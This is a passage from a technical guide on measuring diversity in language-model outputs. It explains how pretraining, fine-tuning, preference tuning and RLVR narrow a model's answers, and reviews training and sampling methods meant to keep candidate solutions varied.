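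$$\text{U@}k = \sum_s\left[1-\binom{n-c_s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

To estimate how many distinct correct strategies a model will produce in k draws, apply the pass@k estimator to each strategy separately and add the results. This number can differ widely between models with similar coverage. With 128 draws per question, two models trained by different methods had coverage of 74.8% and 73.7%, but the first produced 9.1 correct strategies per question and the second 6.2.

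A query's syntax tree is only a rough guide to its approach, though, because a trivial rewrite can change the tree without changing the approach. Plans in ordinary prose don't have a syntax tree, so someone has to define the classes, and the measured diversity depends largely on that choice.

### What an effective number weights

A plain count doesn't reflect how common each class is. The model can produce all five migration strategies, but an engineer who reads three plans has a 51% chance of finding that all three use a live copy. An effective number accounts for the shares by giving the number of equally common strategies that would have the same spread. Its value depends on how heavily the formula weights the common strategies. The table applies four versions to the running example, where the shares are 80%, 12%, 5%, 2% and 1%. The last column shows the effect of removing the rarest strategy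 and adding its 1% to the live copy's share.

| Measure | Formula | Running example | Without the rarest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies | count of $p_s>0$ | 5 | 4 |
| Exponential of entropy | $\exp(-\sum p_s\ln p_s)$ | 2.03 | 1.92 |
| Inverse sum of squared shares | $1/\sum p_s^2$ | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Inverse of the largest share | $1/\max p_s$ | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The sum of squared shares is the chance that two random plans use the same strategy, here 66%. The live copy contributes 64 of those 66 points, so the inverse of the sum, about 1.5, mostly reflects the default. Entropy gives rare strategies more weight, which raises the figure to about 2.0. The four less common strategies make up a fifth of the plans but supply three-quarters of the entropy. The plain count gives a 1% strategy the same weight as an 80% one.

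All four measures belong to a family that ecologists use to count species. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score into a similar family. It recommends measuring diversity with versions that emphasise rare items, and detecting duplicates with the version that depends only on the largest eigenvalue.

No single effective number describes the pool, because a value of 2 can mean either two equally common strategies or one dominant strategy and several rare ones. These cases call for different decisions about further sampling. Someone choosing a plan probably learns most from knowing both the number of strategies and the share of candidates that use the most common one.

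### Counting only valid candidates

There are many more ways to write a bad plan than a good one, so errors can make a pool look varied. Suppose the engineer gets 50 plans from a new prompt. Of these, 24 use a live copy, four use double writing, two use backup and catch-up, and the other 20 each depend on a different feature that the old database lacks. That makes 23 strategies, but only three of them could work.

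NoveltyBench contains a real case. Among the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, all now old, the tiny Llama-3.2-1B had the highest number of classes, with 6.7 in ten outputs. Gemma-2-2B had 5.7. On a combined measure of novelty and quality, however, Gemma scored 4.6 out of 10 and Llama only 2.8. That measure assumes that a user reads the outputs in order and asks for another with probability p after each one:

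$$\text{utility} = \frac{v_1+p\,v_2+p^2v_3+\dots+p^{k-1}v_k}{1+p+p^2+\dots+p^{k-1}}$$

Here $v_i$ is 0 if output i falls in a class the user has already seen. Otherwise it is a reward model's quality score from 1 to 10. The researchers set p to 0.8, so ten copies of a perfect answer would score 2.2. The combined figure is convenient for ranking models, but it can't show whether a low score comes from repetition or poor quality.

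To measure *quality-filtered diversity*, Karouzos and colleagues calculate embedding distance once for all outputs ($D_a$) and once for the correct outputs alone ($D_c$). The difference is the variety that came from errors. Post-training had reduced $D_a$ on both IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, and the HumanEval programming problems. On IFEval, 83% of the reduction remained among correct outputs. On HumanEval, less than 10% remained, so most of the lost variety consisted of wrong programs. The calculation needs at least two correct outputs per prompt, which excludes the hardest problems.

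Moussa and colleagues use a measure called effective diversity, which combines correctness and difference in every pair:

$$\text{ED} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}r_i r_j\,(1-\text{sim}_{ij})$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if output i is correct and 0 otherwise. A pair adds to the total only if both outputs are correct, and it adds more the less alike they are.

They also define *strategy retention*, which tracks particular strategies through a change to the model. If $S_0$ is the set of correct strategies found before the change and $S_m$ the set found after it, then for one question

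$$\text{retention} = \frac{|S_m\cap S_0|}{|S_0|}$$

averaged over questions for which $S_0$ has at least two members. The same calculation works for a change of prompt. If a new prompt produces three of the five original migration strategies and two new ones, the count stays at five but retention is 60%. The engineer would want to know which two had gone. Retention depends on the number of draws as well, since 128 draws miss a 1% strategy 28% of the time. Even an unchanged model would therefore usually score below 100% on a second batch, and a fair comparison has to include that figure.

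### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

The choice of measure and baseline is central to a dispute about how repetitive language models are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. They chose 100 of these requests, sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, and measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings.

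Jiang and colleagues claimed that each model repeats itself. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. As a baseline, randomly paired answers from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. They also claimed that different models give much the same answers, with average similarities between models of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues warned that combining several models may therefore add less variety than people expect.

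Their main example was a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models and reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 750 answers from 15 newer models. They had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what it compared time to, rather than relying on a plot. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, followed by a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%), a weaver (13.6%) and many rarer metaphors. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers used several metaphors. The original team also shared its answers from 43 models with them, and in those a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and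 weaving in only 3.3%.

The plot was misleading because it compressed 1,536-dimensional embeddings into two dimensions. In the new data, the best two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. The choice of time as the topic also favoured the original claim, because answers within each model were more similar for time than for any of the other 11 topics in the re-analysis.

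The answers are still not diverse. Among the 617 that used only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors by the entropy formula was 1.86, and two equally common metaphors would give 2. One dominant idea with a tail of rarer ones is still more encouraging for anyone drawing samples than only two ideas, because further draws could turn up the rarer ones. But much of the tail came from five models that tended to answer with a list, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether every model has a tail.

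Their more general objection is to the baseline, which pairs answers to unrelated requests. Such answers share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. They therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72. Of these pairs, 20% or 32% were above the 0.8 threshold, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm decided which ideas were different.

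A smaller effect remains. In the original study, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The comparison pairs also came from models, so their rate already includes any similarity from a shared writing style.

Neither study measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does it 80% of the time might have collapsed onto one metaphor, or might be reproducing human habits fairly accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that most were AI-written and did not use them. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish the hivemind, but leave open whether it exists.

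### Comparing models with people

Davey and colleagues had a human baseline, though for other requests. They used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and selected 390 prompts in 13 languages, most of them with at least three human answers. They then drew 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 open models. The average similarities were:

| Pair of answers to the same prompt | Cosine similarity |
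|---|---|
| Same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fair comparison is between different models and different people, because nobody can sample the same person 50 times from a fresh start. That gap is 0.093, less than half the gap between one model and a group of people, and it appeared in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have distorted the comparison. Cutting every text to 500 characters barely changed the gap for repeated answers from one model, both in the lexical measure and in the one embedding space where the researchers tried it.

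*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites some supporting evidence from Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for the structure of the responses. Models are therefore probably more repetitive than groups of people on open-ended requests. We still don't know how much more repetitive their ideas are, because these measures track similarity and don't count ideas. The 23 models also didn't include the leading commercial ones.

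Comparing a pool with human answers can also reveal gaps that diversity scores miss. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared generated teaching material with material by human experts. It found that prompts and training aimed at diversity could raise the diversity scores while concentrating the output further on teaching practices that were already over-represented.

Zhang and colleagues wrote eight answers themselves to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. Because the writers all worked or studied at the same university, the researchers regard the variety in these answers as an approximate lower bound on human variety. Most of the models still produced less varied answers than the writers did.

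### A procedure for a batch of plans

For plans in ordinary prose, the most reliable method available is to sort them by hand, or with a language model whose labels someone has checked.

1. **Define validity and the strategy classes before sampling.** Write down what a plan must do to be usable and which differences matter. For the migration, the classes might depend on how the data moves and when traffic switches over, but not on the choice of tool. Include an "other" class and a rule for dividing it. Fixing the definitions in advance prevents anyone from splitting classes afterwards until the count looks impressive.

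2. **Label blind.** Remove the model's name, the prompt and the selector's score from each plan, and shuffle the plans from all sources together. Decide whether each plan is valid before assigning its strategy.

3. **Check the labels.** Have a second person label a sample independently, and report how often the two agree. If a language model does the labelling, test it on pairs with known answers, including one strategy in two very different wordings and two strategies in the same template. Report the share of plans that fit no class. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for unusual metaphors, the share of answers their labeller could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%, which made the idea counts hard to interpret.

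4. **Compare with a baseline of the same size.** Independent plans from experienced engineers would be the best comparison, provided that they didn't use a model to write them. A batch from the default prompt or from another model is cheaper, but it shows only whether one source is more varied than the other. Larger batches contain more strategies, so use equal numbers of draws, or use U@k to estimate both at the same k.

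5. **Report validity beside diversity.** Give the number of draws, the share that were valid, the number of valid strategies, the share of the most common one, and an effective number with its formula.

The earlier batch of 50 plans fell into classes of 41, 6, 1, 1 and 1. If all the plans are valid, the results would be 50 draws, 100% valid, five strategies, 82% live copies, and an effective number of strategies of 1.5, calculated as the inverse of the sum of squared shares. Three of the five strategies each appear in only one plan, so their labels should be checked first.

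## How training narrows a model's answers, and training that keeps them varied

If 80% of a model's migration plans use a live copy, people may recommend live copies that often, or training may have raised the share. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of its data, while post-training rewards it for answers that someone has marked as good. The usual post-training methods don't require the model to keep producing more than one such answer.

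### How much variety survives pretraining

Some variety disappears before post-training begins. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, studied three open model families whose training text is public. They took openings of three to five tokens from that text and compared the models' continuations with the next few tokens in the corpus. They measured variety with an effective number, related to the Vendi Score, that subtracts the variety already present in the openings. For OLMo, it was 339 in the training text, 297 when the model sampled from its unaltered probabilities, and 219 under greedy decoding. Pythia and GPT-Neo, with unaltered sampling, scored about 8% lower than their training text.

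Those gaps are modest, and they concern fragments of two to four tokens, so they are weak evidence about whether a model would omit a whole strategy. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports a test on dialogue using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Pretrained models had roughly the same perplexity on human text as on their own outputs, as expected if they had learned the human distribution well. Instruction-tuned models had very low perplexity on their own outputs and much higher perplexity on human text, so most of the narrowing seems to happen after pretraining.

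### Fine-tuning on a few teachers' answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its example answers. Developers often generate those examples with a stronger model, called the teacher. If the teacher proposes a live copy for nearly every migration request, the model being trained learns to write clear plans, but it also learns to propose a live copy nearly every time.

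Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate these two lessons by writing the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

Here z is the content of the answer, such as its topic or approach. R is how often the model chooses each kind of content, and Q is how it turns that content into text. Developers mostly want to change Q, but ordinary fine-tuning also trains the model to match the examples' narrow R.

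If this account is right, a model that fits the examples more closely should be less varied. Springer and colleagues had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time", then used a language model to label each story's location, genre and six other attributes. Variety increased with model size among the base models but decreased among the instruction-tuned ones. The released instruction-tuned models had also been through preference tuning, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. But in the researchers' own training runs, models that fit the fine-tuning data more closely were less varied, and adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further.

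### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference tuning could narrow a model's answers even if the reward model predicted people's choices perfectly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters tend to prefer familiar text over less familiar text that is equally good, which they call *typicality bias*. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, choosing pairs whose two answers had the same correctness score. The answer that was more probable under a pretrained model tended to have a higher helpfulness score.

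Their argument for why this causes mode collapse has four steps:

1. Write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for familiarity: $r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of answer y under the model before preference tuning.
2. Preference tuning usually maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the new model's outputs, so it penalises the new model for moving away from the old one.
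3. The model that does best on this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.
4. Substituting the reward from step 1 gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the last factor cancels, leaving the original distribution raised to a power greater than one. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, the power is 2. If each migration strategy counts as a single answer, the live copy would then rise from 80% to 97%, double writing would fall from 12% to 2%, and the other three would together make up less than 0.5%.

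The evidence for the bias is good, but its size is harder to estimate. Two answers with the same correctness score may still differ in quality. A familiar answer may be easier to follow, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is not biased. The estimates of α (0.57 and 0.65, depending on the pretrained model) also use the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. They therefore support the direction of the effect but can't be used in the formula to predict how far a given model will collapse.

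### A weak penalty for leaving the original model

The expression in step 3 applies to any reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to compare two answers, a and b:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with its lead in reward, so even a small lead can matter a lot. With β = 0.001, an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If a reward model scored double writing 0.01 higher than the other strategies, the model that best satisfies the objective would almost always propose double writing, even if the lead were only noise in the reward model.

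When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the original odds remain. Suppose a checker accepts all five migration strategies, and the live-copy strategy was 80 times as likely as the move-on-first-use strategy before training. The ideal trained model keeps that ratio whatever the value of β, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the rare strategy more likely relative to the common one.

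On this account, the training objective is best satisfied by a collapsed model, so a better optimiser would only produce collapse more reliably. GX-Chen and colleagues found that both directions of the KL divergence tend to favour a single group of answers when the penalty is weak or the correct answers earn equal rewards. Some researchers had blamed collapse on the direction used in training and expected the other to preserve more answers.

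### Reinforcing the correct answer that is already common

In maths and programming, developers often reward correctness alone, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm, GRPO, draws a group of candidates for each problem, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of candidates with positive advantage A and lowers the probability of the others. A correct answer earns the same reward no matter how many similar answers the model has already produced.

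A simplified model with one logit per strategy shows why the common strategy gains. Let J be the overall success rate. The gradient of J with respect to the logit of a correct strategy with share p is

$$p\,(1-J)$$

Suppose half of all plans fail, while 40% succeed with a live copy, 6% with double-writing and 0.5% with move on first use. The logits for these three strategies then rise in proportion to 0.20, 0.03 and 0.0025, so the live copy pulls further ahead at every step. The effect fades as J approaches 1, so most of this narrowing happens while the model is still learning to be correct. Sampling makes the narrowing worse for rare strategies, because a 0.5% strategy appears in only about 8% of groups of 16 candidates and gets no direct reinforcement from the other groups.

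d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, show under idealised assumptions that this loop ends with one winner, and that a solution's chance of recovering shrinks towards zero as it becomes rare. The KL penalty can resist the process. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it only opposes a pressure that comes from maximising average reward, so developers must tune it carefully. This also explains how correct answers can narrow even though GX-Chen and colleagues' formula preserves their odds. The formula describes the end point of training with a penalty, while actual runs stop early and some use no penalty at all.

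### Tracing the loss through one model family

Researchers noticed the loss of variety well before they could say which stage of training caused it. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Karouzos and colleagues could compare stages because the developers of Olmo 3 released checkpoints from each one. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt from 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from maths and code to summaries, stories and contested questions.

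The checkpoints belong to three lineages, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, which share a base model. Think learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples generated by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources and trained it to answer directly. Both then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and then through reinforcement learning. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

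| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective modes in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. It was 1.3 on the GSM8K maths problems. For stories it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a language-model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

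Think and Instruct both lost the most variety at supervised fine-tuning, but Instruct lost another 23 points at DPO, where Think lost only 4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the data. Instruct's fine-tuning supports this explanation, since it started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and its broader examples recovered a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. But Instruct's examples also differed in format and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The broader data also didn't increase the final variety, since both lineages finished at about the same level.

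The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety partly because training changed them less, so the result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is harmless. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

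Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On Karouzos and colleagues' quality-filtered measure, if variety falls by 0.20 among all outputs and by 0.12 among correct ones, 60% of the loss counts as real narrowing and the rest as removed errors. Real narrowing made up 57–64% of the loss in maths and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Both results fall between the extremes described earlier for IFEval and HumanEval. Post-training can therefore remove mostly errors on one task and mostly good alternatives on another.

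The narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling repeatedly. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, though Think had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning suppressed, which both had about 49% accuracy on algebra problems. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think. Suppressing the reasoning did not restore Think's variety, so the collapse was in the trained weights, not in the answer format.

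These results come from one model family. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can be either less or more varied than the target distribution, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Does reinforcement learning add solutions or only favour old ones?

A model that concentrates on its most common correct routes should do better in one attempt but may do worse in a thousand. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RLVR on maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but their base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k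 = 128.

A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of draws and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 draws, average coverage falls from almost 100% to 61%, because the trained model usually fails to solve B in any of them.

Lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that each model rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. They also found that the trained models' solutions were already probable under the base models. They concluded that current RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's answers did extend coverage, so it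 can let a model solve new problems while making its answers to each problem more alike.

The main reply is that coverage does fall, but that the fall has been misinterpreted. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but with continued training it lost the ability to solve others, so the gains didn't show in the total. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, coverage at k = 256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

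The second experiment is more convincing than the first. If the base model solves a problem in 0.2% of draws, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Some of the "new" solutions could therefore have appeared without training, and only a second batch from the base model would show how many.

The hardest problems are also difficult to learn from, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every candidate in a group fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limits of standard RLVR to this and proposes a curriculum that separates problems the model solves easily, can barely solve, and never solves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens selection where the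 base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

The dispute matters less at the sample sizes most people use. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training base models with GRPO changed their average coverage on six maths benchmarks only slightly after 32 draws. Coverage rose from 48.9% to 50.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and fell from 54.7% to 52.2% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The loss was clearer with more draws. When Moussa and colleagues trained a model to write database queries, GRPO at least doubled its first-try accuracy from 25.3%, but coverage after 128 draws fell from 73.6% to about 69%. A trained model is probably the better source for ten candidates, but the base model is worth testing if you can draw hundreds and have a reliable checker.

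### Counting the solutions that disappear

Coverage doesn't show how many correct solutions a model has kept. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems that have many correct answers and a program that identifies each correct answer. In one of its five domains, the model must colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. In another, it must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target number.

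Researchers measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different, before and after RLVR. For Qwen2.5-3B, that chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training algorithms in each domain. The model initially solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. This is more direct evidence that the model lost alternative solutions than a fall in embedding distance, because mistakes and wording don't affect the count.

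Seven leading commercial and open models averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem, although some problems had up to 355. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 128 hard graph problems on each of eight attempts, but the eight attempts at a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Drawing more samples hardly helped. On Python problems with several hundred acceptable results, 512 draws produced only one to four of them. Without earlier checkpoints, it is impossible to tell how much of this narrowness came from reinforcement learning. How much it matters also depends on the task, since a user who needs one valid colouring loses nothing by getting the same one every time.

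### Rewards for more than one good answer

One remedy is to reward the best of k candidates instead of the average candidate. For a problem with success rate p, the gradient of coverage with respect to p is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With k = 8, this is about 7.5 for a problem with a 1% success rate and 0.06 for one with 50%. Training therefore puts most of its weight on hard problems and little on those the model can already solve in a few attempts. Tajwar and colleagues introduced MaxRL in 2026, which combines this kind of objective across different values of k. In Moussa and colleagues' experiments, MaxRL kept coverage at 73.7% after 128 draws, about the base model's level. But it retained no more than 39% of the base model's correct strategies, because a reward for at least one success is the same whether or not the successes differ.

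Multi-answer reinforcement learning (Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to put several different answers in one response. The model can then take earlier answers into account when it writes each new one, which it can't do when it samples answers independently. But the response is longer, and the answers are no longer independent.

Other methods reward difference directly. DARLING multiplies each answer's quality by its diversity, so an original but useless answer earns little, as does a good answer that repeats the others. MoDA, the mode-conditioned method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), uses a quality threshold instead. It adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" to the prompt and gets one answer from each of six numbered roles. It then rewards each answer for its distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if the answer's quality exceeds a threshold set by the original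 model's answers to the same prompt. Without the role instruction, the model behaves as it ordinarily does.

When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. Embedding distance on four open-ended tasks rose by 156%, and average accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points. The distance figure somewhat overstates the gain in variety, since training rewarded a very similar quantity. The researchers also had to penalise excessive length, changes of language and leaked role labels, which all make answers look different without offering a different idea.

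GX-Chen and colleagues use their formula to derive a much smaller correction, called MARA. It gives good answers a bonus for being improbable under the original model, just large enough to make all good answers equally likely in theory. A strategy with a probability of 1% needs a bonus of $\beta\ln 80$ to become as likely as one with 80%, which is about 0.004 when β is 0.001. They report more diversity with no loss of quality on language and chemical-design tasks. For long plans, though, an improbable text may only be an ordinary live-copy plan in odd wording, so the bonus could reward unusual phrasing rather than a different strategy.

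Defining the classes in advance avoids that problem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which removes the advantage that common outcomes have. *MaD-RL* (2026) sorts each group of outputs into categories and rewards the model for matching a target distribution over them. An engineer could set an equal target for each of the five migration strategies, but would have to identify the strategies first.

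### Replaying solutions that would otherwise disappear

Moussa and colleagues' EliteReplay protects rare solutions by collecting them before training starts. It has three steps:

1. Sample correct solutions from the base model and have another language model use them to define a list of possible approaches.
2. For each question, ask the base model to try approaches that are still missing. Check every result and store at most one correct solution for each combination of approach and structure.
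3. Run GRPO, but add a small loss, with a weight of 5%, that raises the probability of the stored solutions.

The table compares the result with GRPO and three other methods. The last column covers questions with two valid readings and gives the share for which 128 draws included a correct query for each reading.

| Model | Coverage after 128 draws | Base strategies kept | Both readings found |
|---|---|---|---|
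| Base model | 73.6% | – | 37.0% |
| Four other methods | 68–74% | 34–39% | at most 14.2% |
| EliteReplay | 74.8% | 62% | 27.0% |

All the trained models were right on the first try 52–56% of the time, so the extra variety reduced accuracy only slightly. EliteReplay raised first-try accuracy from 28.3% to 35.5% on maths problems that were not in its training data, while three of the other methods slightly lowered it. But EliteReplay lost more than a third of the base model's strategies, and it needs a search before training and a verifier for every stored solution.

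d'Aliberti and colleagues collect solutions during training instead. Their method, Re:Max, adds replay to MaxRL. It stores one correct example of each solution when it first appears and then trains on all the stored solutions equally, so that a solution found once gets as much practice as one found a hundred times. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, coverage after eight draws was 90% higher than with Dr. GRPO, and the effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as high. Adding the same replay to Dr. GRPO raised coverage almost as much, so replay probably deserves most of the credit.

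Equal weighting also matters. When solutions were replayed in proportion to how often the model had found them, the model produced about 0.6 fewer colourings per graph problem. Methods that changed the reward instead had uneven results across the five domains. GAPO, which rewards less frequent answers, nearly tripled the effective number of solutions in one domain but did little in most of the others. A stronger KL penalty also preserved variety but usually reduced coverage, though it did better than replay in two domains where the original model was varied. Replay can't recover a solution that never appears during sampling, but EliteReplay's search at least prompts for the missing ones.

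### Changing which tokens get the credit

GRPO gives every token in a candidate the same credit or blame. Yeo and colleagues argue that this misses a useful distinction between tokens where the model had several likely continuations and tokens where it was nearly certain. They took correct and incorrect maths solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model, cut each one at an uncertain or a confident point, and generated 64 continuations from there. Continuations of correct solutions reached the correct answer 39% of the time from uncertain points and 58% from confident ones. For incorrect solutions, the figures were 16% and 7%.

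Their method, Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization (EAPO), therefore gives more credit to uncertain choices in correct solutions and more blame to confident choices in incorrect ones. The weight of token t is

$$w_t\propto e^{\kappa\,\text{sign}(A)\,h_t}$$

where $h_t$ is the model's uncertainty at that token on a scale from 0 to 1, and κ controls how much the weights differ. The weights average 1 within each candidate, so the method redistributes credit without changing the total. Incorrect solutions get less blame at the points where another continuation might have worked.

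With EAPO, the 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 31.0% accuracy on the six maths benchmarks, compared with 24.5% with GRPO. Its average coverage after 32 draws was 61.3%, compared with 50.4%. The gains were much smaller for a model that had already learned to reason, with coverage of 88.9% against 86.6%. EAPO is easy to try because it needs no extra model and little extra computation. But it doesn't compare strategies with one another, so it can't preserve a particular one.

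### Keeping the choice of content out of fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues start earlier, in pretraining, to protect R, the model's choice of content, from the fine-tuning examples. Before each pretraining document, they put a short annotation describing the document's topic, domain, main action and named entities. The model learns to write an annotation and then a text that fits it. The fine-tuning examples have annotations too, but the training program ignores errors in predicting them, so the model learns to write answers that fit an annotation without learning which annotations the examples favour. When a user sends a prompt, the model first generates an annotation and then writes an answer to match.

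The researchers report that, in the best case, models trained this way lost one-sixth as much diversity as models with ordinary fine-tuning. On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter version closed about 85% of the gap with its base model. Annotated models also became more varied as they got larger, the reverse of the usual pattern. The main drawback is that the annotations have to be in the pretraining data, so a team that starts from somebody else's finished model can't use the method.

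## Getting different candidates by changing the prompt or the sampling

Without retraining a model, users can get different candidates by changing how tokens are sampled or what the prompt contains. Most people try raising the temperature first because it means changing only one setting. Changing the prompt has worked much better on tasks where researchers can count the valid answers, but the evidence on open-ended tasks is mixed.

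### Why a higher temperature disappoints

Suppose a single token decides the migration strategy, and the tokens for the five strategies have the probabilities from the running example. If no other tokens existed, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would cut the probability of the live copy from 80% to 52% and raise that of move on first use from 1% to 6%. But the vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 other tokens, most of which would begin nonsense. If they share 0.1% of the probability equally at T = 1, they have 25% of it at T = 1.5 and 85% at T = 2, because there are so many of them, even though each one is still very unlikely.

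Cutoff rules try to prevent this by discarding low-ranked tokens before the draw:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

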